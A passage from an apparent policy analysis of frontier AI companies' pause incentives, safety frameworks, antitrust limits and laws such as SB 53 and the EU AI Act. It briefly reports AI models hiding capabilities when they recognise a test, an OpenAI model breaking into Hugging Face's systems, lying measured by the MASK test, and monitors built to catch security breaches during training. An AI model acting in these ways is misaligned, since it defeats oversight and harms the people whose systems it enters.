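So far the firm has cared only about safety. Suppose now that pausing also costs it money, and let *k* be that cost as a fraction of the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe. If the cost is the same whether or not the rival follows, the threshold becomes (*b* − *a* + *k*)/(*b* − *c*). For the two firms above, the required chance of being followed is:

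| Cost of pausing (*k*) | Firm at 20% | Firm at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 43% | 6% |
| 0.20 | No chance is high enough | 22% |
| 0.50 | No chance is high enough | 53% |

Anyone who counts the deaths of eight billion people as their own loss will treat *k* as almost zero, however large the profits. A shareholder who cares only about money can lose no more than their investment. If a pause would cost a fifth of the company's value, *k* is 0.20 for that shareholder. They would oppose the pause at a 20% risk even if every rival was certain to join it. Most executives are between these two cases, because they own shares but would also die in a catastrophe.

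Tan's two remedies change these quantities from outside. Making companies liable for catastrophe increases what they stand to lose, which lowers *k*. Sharing the winner's profits reduces what a company loses by coming second. Liability is obviously weaker when nobody would survive to sue, but Tan replies that it can still deter developers in advance because they can't tell whether a failure would be survivable.

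Benefits to other people work like profit in the formula. If AI would cure diseases or prevent other disasters, every month of delay postpones those benefits, which is a respectable reason to keep building. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save it. He called this number his "Faust parameter" (Häggström, 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*). Such benefits could tip the decision towards building at a risk of a few per cent, but are very unlikely to do so at 98%, when hardly anyone would live to enjoy them.

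A leader who believes catastrophe is almost certain can still have a reason to build if they doubt their own reasoning enough. A firm that simply wants the lowest expected risk should act on its average estimate, after allowing for the chance that it is wrong. If an executive's reasoning points to a 98% risk, but they see even odds that it is mistaken and the true figure is 2%, they should act on 50%. At that level, the ceiling on the threshold is 51%, and distrust of a rival can again justify continuing.

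Doubt is normally a reason to wait before risking something irreversible like extinction, especially when a paused training run can be restarted. Economists have long held that the value of waiting rises with the harm a mistake would do, but Tan notes that the prospect of coming second reduces that value. A company with a year's lead could spend several months looking for better evidence and still be ahead, while one with a lead of a few weeks could not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing between racing and a moratorium, therefore includes the capability gap as well as the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled system and technological uncertainty.

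### Cheap talk and costly signals

A firm that wants others to follow its pause has to convince them that it means what it says. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for communication that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that such talk can be pure noise, but can carry information when the speaker and the listener want similar enough things. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road have no reason to lie about which way they will swerve, because both want to avoid a crash.

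Whether AI companies are in that position depends on the same numbers as before. Suppose two firms both put the risk of catastrophe at 98% if they continue and 2% if both pause. Each would rather stop with the other than continue alone, so "we will stop if you do" is believable even though a firm gives up nothing by saying it. If the risk of continuing is 20% and the winner gets an enormous market, each might prefer to continue while the other stops. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Promises to stop mean little in that situation. In a June 2026 report quoted in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic wrote of its own industry that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the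 lead.

Costly signals work even between parties that don't trust each other. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who asked in 1973 why people study subjects they will never use. The answer, as *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) summarises it, is that a degree shows employers that a candidate is clever enough to finish it, which less clever people can't fake.

A delay shows that an AI company sincerely fears disaster only if it costs more than an insincere company would gain from it and less than a sincere one would. Suppose a six-month delay would earn any company $1 billion in goodwill from customers, recruits and regulators, and a company whose leaders fear disaster would also value the extra safety at $4 billion. If the delay costs $500 million, both kinds of company will announce one, so outsiders can't tell them apart. If it costs $2 billion, only the sincere company will.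 An observer therefore needs to know what a company gained from a delay as well as what it gave up.

A company can also give up the ability to break its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the forbidden option difficult or impossible. An AI company could come close to such a guarantee by letting an outside body decide when training resumes. A warning would be much more credible if the company also published, in advance, the test result that would make it stop.

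Even then, outsiders may struggle to judge a commitment, because the work is so complex. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests looking beyond explicit promises to what organisations reveal in the ordinary course of business, and to practices such as allowing audits. By that standard, asking for a law is ambiguous. A company that really wanted a joint pause would need both safety rules and an exemption from antitrust law, but Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

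### Pausing together

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which developers would follow a shared rule instead of guessing what their rivals will do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes its five steps. Evaluators first test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. Other developers then learn of the failure and do the same. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place. Work resumes only once it meets certain safety thresholds.

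The trigger is thus a failed test, and nobody has to agree on the probability of doom. Alaga and Schuett compare four versions, which differ in what would make a developer stop and, on Felstead's analysis, in their legal risk:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | Considerable |
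| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with a shared auditor | Uncertain |
| Pausing requirements | Laws or regulations | None |

Public pressure is the weakest reason to stop, and when pausing is voluntary, a developer has little assurance that others will follow. A contract or a shared auditor would make others more likely to pause too, but only among the companies that sign.

All four versions also depend on the tests. Häggström, a mathematician, doubts that current testing methods are good enough. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. If a dangerous model passes, a scheme that starts with a failed test will not take effect.

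### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits, but presume some kinds illegal *per se*, without that weighing. Agreements between competitors to restrict output are normally treated as illegal *per se*, and Felstead warns that a contract to pause development could look like one. The shared auditor arrangement would be easier to defend because the tests would be independent and objective, but one firm's failed test would still suppress another firm's output.

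Companies that agree to pause together may violate antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would make their work unsafe. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts. An AI company that defended a joint pause as a way to reduce the risk of extinction would be making a similar argument with far higher stakes. No court has yet decided whether those stakes would change the ruling.

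The antitrust suit that followed the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 could test the question. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four paying subscribers to AI chatbots brought it against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Their main evidence is Amodei's public essay of 12 September and the favourable public replies that the heads of the other companies posted the same day. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. As Felstead explains, the key element of such a claim is an agreement, and courts have refused to infer one merely because competitors behave alike. The plaintiffs will have to show that the replies were more than separate statements of opinion.

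Companies have asked for an antitrust exemption, but few people in Washington seem willing to grant one. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one recalled that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

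Many of the same experts would welcome official guidance, but there is little of it. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and did not ask the public what new ones should contain until February 2026, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). Several experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. A letter would be quicker than a statute, but it would not stop customers from suing.

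The law leaves any company free to pause on its own, or to obey a government order that all companies pause, so it is no excuse for continuing to build. It is an obstacle to private agreements between companies, which could give each company confidence that its rivals would also pause, without waiting for a government to act.

### Whether the risk is theirs to take

Continuing to build may be wrong even if it is rational for the company. Häggström asks the reader to imagine a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that an AI company releasing a potentially catastrophic model has even more reason for restraint than the driver. The possible benefits are much greater than five minutes saved, but everyone's life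 is at stake, nobody can calculate the risk reliably, and the company hasn't asked the people whose lives it would risk.

Häggström does not demand zero risk, but he declines to name an exact limit. He judges the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages and says developers should have to show that the risk is low before they deploy a model. He also warns against applying a limit to each model separately, because if each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

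Consent is harder to apply than the taxi story suggests. Giving every affected person a veto would block all large projects, but without a veto some people bear a risk they never accepted. Häggström concedes this and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue. He thinks this has not happened.

The best reply to Häggström is to add a second, more reckless driver who will take the wheel if the first gets out. If the taxi will go over the bridge either way, the passengers should want the careful driver to stay. Similarly, if a company's participation lowered the risk of extinction from 25% to 20%, leaving would add 400 million expected deaths, and a clean conscience would be a poor reason to withdraw. Häggström answers that "someone else will do it" explains such behaviour without excusing it, and compares it to always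 defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. This is a good answer to companies that could stop the race together and don't try, but it is less convincing against a company that has tried and found that nobody will join.

The risk that a reckless competitor would build AI instead justifies much less than what companies are doing. A careful company still has to develop AI as slowly as the situation allows, and someone outside the company should judge whether it is careful. A company that relies on this defence also has to accept a verified joint pause when one is offered, because the reckless competitor would then have stopped too.

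## Conditions for stopping in company safety policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies also promised that, in the most extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

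Taken literally, this is a strong promise, because it covers training as well as release and makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, so a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop. The commitments are also voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. The UK government called it a world first for companies from the US, China and the Middle East to sign together, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were not among the sixteen signatories.

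### What each company has promised

Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, and the other four companies published theirs between May 2024 and August 2025. Most of the frameworks set thresholds for the same abilities, usually hacking, automating AI research, and helping with biological or chemical weapons. These frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold.

The main company safety policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. They differ in what happens when safeguards are not ready.

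| Company and version | What triggers a stop | What stops | Who decides | Who checks | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that can automate AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its rivals at that level have contained the risk | Training and release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Outside firm reviews procedure about once a year; outside review of some risk reports | Yes, within the trigger itself |
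| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability without adequate safeguards | Release at High, development too at Critical | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Board committee | Yes, it may lower its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A "critical capability level" without an approved safety case | Public release, and some large-scale internal use; no automatic halt to training | Internal governance bodies | Outside experts, where the company sees fit | Partly, for protection against theft |
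| Microsoft, February 2025 | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and release | Executive officers or their delegates | Internal audit and the board | None explicit |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that gives significant help towards a catastrophe, or "uniquely" enables one | Release in the first case, development in the second | Senior managers | Mostly internal | Implied by "uniquely" |
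| xAI, August 2025 | Scores beyond set limits on tests of weapons questions and honesty | Release | Internal staff | Mostly internal | None explicit |

Microsoft's framework contains the plainest promise of the six. If the company identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. This resembles Suleyman's promise not to continue until Microsoft could prove a system safe, but it reverses the burden of proof. Microsoft has to stop only after it finds such a risk, so a danger that its tests miss would not trigger a pause.

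Microsoft has since drafted a second document, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it released on 14 September 2026 for six weeks of public comment. *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the 37-page code in detail. Under the code, Microsoft's models must not resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or widen their own tasks. The company writes that people should reject a technology they cannot keep under control, and that it would give up some generality, autonomy or capability to keep that control. But the code mainly governs how models behave, and Huxiu mentions no test result that would require Microsoft to stop training. Microsoft did not train its existing models on the code and plans to use it for new ones from 2027. It has not paused its superintelligence research.

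In its safety framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The word "uniquely" implicitly allowed Meta to continue if a competitor had already released a model that could do the same thing. The framework also covered only hacking and biological and chemical weapons, so a model's escape from human control would not by itself have required Meta to stop.

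xAI was the most precise, because it set numerical limits. One of its conditions for release was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test called MASK, which puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise hold to be true. An outsider could easily check whether xAI had kept this promise, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

### From test result to decision at OpenAI

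Under its framework, for example, OpenAI tests its models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It looks for abilities that could cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger. OpenAI then needs security controls while developing the model and safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. In hacking, that could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In self-improvement, a model would qualify, for example, if AI cut the time between generations of models to a fifth of what equivalent progress took in 2024 and kept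 it there for several months.

For each kind of Critical ability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI, the group can recommend anything from approving a release to more testing or stronger protection, and the company's leaders make the final decision. The people who decide whether to halt are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

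Astra was the first model to which OpenAI had to apply the Critical rules. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework requires a halt, not just a slowdown. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and testing met the new security requirements, while a "significant number" of other workloads stayed paused until they did. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical.

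OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified the missing safeguards. The rule sets no minimum period and requires no outside approval of the safeguards, so OpenAI can end a halt by writing a standard and deciding that its own work meets it. However, OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it was sure that the model was Critical, when a company looking for a loophole could have used the inconclusive tests as a reason to wait.

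### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still included a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

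Anthropic loosened the details of its safety policy before it weakened its promise to pause. In October 2024, it stopped requiring stricter safeguards for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help, and instead required only more tests and faster preparation. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

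In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next level of security had to withstand. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it sold under that level. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. The explanation is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a requirement just before having to meet it.

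Even before 2026, Anthropic's promise had an exception based on competitors' actions. From October 2024, a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic invoked the exception openly, acknowledged the overall risk, and pressed the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, removed the unilateral promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include the demanding standard, which requires a developer to make a strong argument that its models will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still current on 2 December 2026, according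 to Anthropic.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of this, which it said had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

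Two promises to delay remain, both about what the policy calls "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second promise, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

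Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI's contribution plausibly doubles the pace of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

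METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in a year, which is a narrower measure over a shorter period than the threshold uses. Anthropic had clarified in July that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays constant or slows, even when progress would have been far slower without AI. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It matters which part was activated, because the promises to delay apply only at this threshold.

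Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic wrote the new policy for. They also don't cover dangerous abilities other than automated research. Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close, because the leading US companies are evenly matched. The second promise requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors, including those that publish little.

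Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it likes, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the two promises do not cover. The delay it announced in November shows how much discretion this leaves the company. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", a condition that only the company can judge.

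In some ways the new policy is more open than the old one. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because rivals would create the danger anyway, it must publish that reasoning, describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and explain what it has done to persuade governments to act. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also need the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects board members, to agree to such a decision. A further change may be coming, as Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

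### OpenAI's competitor clause and its stricter rules

Under its first framework, introduced in December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if the rating was medium or below, and could develop it further only if the rating was high or below.

The April 2025 revision replaced those scores with the High and Critical thresholds. The old rating applied after safeguards, while the new one describes what a model can do before them. Under both versions, OpenAI could release a model with dangerous abilities if it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The change was therefore smaller than it sounds in Fortune (2025), which reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after previously refusing to release anything above medium.

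The competitor clause was a bigger change. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for those abilities. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

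It is easier to hold OpenAI to its clause than to hold Anthropic to its new policy. OpenAI must stop unless a specific event occurs, and it must announce when it uses that exception. Anthropic has to stop only in two favourable situations. It therefore has no duty to stop when a rival's safeguards are hard to assess, whereas OpenAI still does.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates from 2023, and models were now reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical then.

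OpenAI introduced stricter rules before the rewrite was ready. Automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. They also watch evaluations in which those models use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Although this rule stops one activity rather than a whole line of models, it may stop more work than the Critical threshold because it responds to what a model has just done, without requiring executives to classify it first.

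Monitoring also requires computing power, estimated at about 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as "a fifth of the machine", but it is less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power. A company indifferent to the risk would avoid this recurring expense.

OpenAI went further in late September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries. This would reverse the burden of proof in the current framework, where the case for stopping starts from a threshold that a model may have crossed. But OpenAI called safety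 cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

Outsiders have also gained some access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Assessors with inside access are much more likely to notice a breach than outsiders who read a company's reports, but they cannot order a halt unless the company gives them that power. Suleyman told Fortune that companies had discussed such arrangements for years but still needed to find a neutral third party and agree on what it would do.

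### The argument over one-sided promises

Critics argue that a company has promised very little if it writes its own promise, judges whether it has kept it and can rewrite it at any time. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the trust, and the company has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect. Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research, though it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. The timing is what critics would expect, but it does not prove that the company rewrote the policy to avoid the threshold.

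Competitor clauses also weaken one another, and the least careful developer could release the others from their promises. Suppose a company with no framework releases a dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements, within the limits of its clause. Anthropic's second promise would lapse because it could no longer have strong evidence that all its competitors had contained the risk. Meta's model would no longer be uniquely dangerous.

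The companies' best defense is that a promise to stop even if rivals continue would commit them to pausing when they believe a pause would make catastrophe more likely. OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, but if several adopt the same thresholds, each knows what its rivals have to do. Honesty is another reason a company should withdraw an unconditional promise it does not expect to keep before the promise falls due.

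This is a good argument against an indefinite pause while rivals race ahead, but a much weaker one for giving up short pauses. The old policy required Anthropic to wait only until its safeguards were ready, which might take a few weeks. A leading developer would not normally lose its place at the frontier or its ability to do safety research by being a few weeks late, and Anthropic chose to accept such a delay in November 2026. It could have kept a promise to pause alone for a limited time, say three months, and made only longer pauses depend on its rivals.

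The argument also relies on each company's belief that it is safer than its rivals. The old promise protected against bias in that belief, because it applied whatever the company thought of its competitors. The change gave Anthropic more flexibility but made it harder for outsiders to tell when it had broken its word.

A conditional promise could still be useful if rivals could see when its conditions were met. That would require each company to let an outside body verify its safeguards and publish the results, so that no company could claim to lack evidence about the others. The current clauses leave each company to judge for itself what its competitors are doing.

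### What the law can compel

Company frameworks have shaped the first laws on frontier AI. GovAI notes that they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In turn, these laws make some of what companies used to do voluntarily compulsory:

| Law | What it can compel | What it cannot compel | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publishing a safety framework and following it, and reporting serious incidents | Any particular threshold, or a promise to stop | $1 million per violation |
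| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Any particular threshold, or a promise to stop | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assessing and reducing severe risks, and withdrawing a model from the EU market | A halt to training a model that the developer has not put on the market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

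SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. They must then follow the published framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if they do not. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

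SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to secretly break a promise in its framework, but the company can still change the framework, including by withdrawing a promise, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

The law may not cover the promises that people quote. Anthropic writes that it deals with SB 53's requirements in "separate compliance frameworks" outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Similarly, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two can define catastrophic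 risk differently, and that the company may go beyond the law in the Preparedness Framework. If a promise to halt appears only in the voluntary document, a prosecutor would first have to show that the law covers that document. A misleading statement about it could still be illegal, but that is harder to prove than a missed requirement.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further than California's law by prohibiting the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to a version that dropped this ban and followed California's law much more closely. Neither state has a rule against releasing a model that is too dangerous.

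The EU comes closest to giving the Seoul promise legal force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. Its signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

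As in Seoul, each signatory writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk. But the European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. No company can remove those powers by revising its policy. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

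The EU's powers are much weaker before a model reaches the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, so the Commission would struggle to stop an American company from training a dangerous model and using it only inside its US offices. Amodei wants American legislation to fill part of this gap. In November 2026 he proposed principles that include permanent evaluators inside companies and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These measures would apply to research as well as products.

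## AI models delayed, restricted or shelved over safety

No US law requires a developer to stop training a dangerous model, so companies have decided when to hold one back. OpenAI and Anthropic account for almost all the cases in which a company has publicly said it held back a model for safety reasons. Both have warned of extreme risk for years, which fits the idea that warnings lead to restraint. But both also publish a lot about their tests, so outsiders may hear more about their delays than about other companies' delays.

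### GPT-2, the first Claude and an open-weight model

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, but released only a small version of it. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI based this concern on the quality of the model's text and had not measured any of these dangers. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

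OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had published a copy, which they said took about $50,000 of computing. Researchers at Cornell University had found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public, and OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The hold cost the company almost no revenue, because it had no product to sell. OpenAI continued the research and in 2020 announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

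Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. He later left to found Anthropic, which trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and didn't release it. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company used the model for safety research instead because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic did not say that any test had found Claude dangerous. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the best public models had come closer to matching it.

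Relative to the size of the company, this may have been the most expensive hold of all. Anthropic gave up a chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT, which quickly became the best-known AI product in the world, though nobody can know whether a small start-up would have had the same success. The hold also did little to prevent a race, which ChatGPT started within the year. Anthropic still became one of the two leading developers, despite missing the beginning of the chatbot market. Its history is therefore evidence against its 2026 argument that a developer which pauses alone will lose its place at the frontier.

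OpenAI's next well-known delay involved an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run such a model's weights, so the company cannot take it back if it turns out to be dangerous. Altman delayed the release twice within four weeks in the summer of 2025, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. He attributed the first delay to an unexpected research result and the second to the need for more safety tests. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, in the week of the second delay, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to spend longer on its own model.

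The second delay lasted 25 days. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which OpenAI's researchers trained the model, as an attacker might, to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It still fell short of the High threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, and the company released it. The published tests make the safety explanation much more credible, although they don't rule out that the company also used the time to improve the product.

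### Stronger safeguards instead of a delay

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological or chemical weapons. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model anyway, but added classifiers to block dangerous requests and made the weights harder to steal. It described these safeguards as a precaution, because it had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that would require them.

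Like Anthropic, OpenAI feared that a model had become dangerous but could not prove it. OpenAI was uncertain about Astra's hacking abilities in August 2026 and, unlike Anthropic, slowed development. Anthropic had prepared its safeguards in advance, while OpenAI still had to build some of its own. A delay can therefore be a sign that a company was unprepared, and simply counting delays would rank the better-prepared company lower.

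A company can make itself look prepared by lowering the standard it has to meet. Anthropic narrowed its security requirement eight days before it released Opus 4.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

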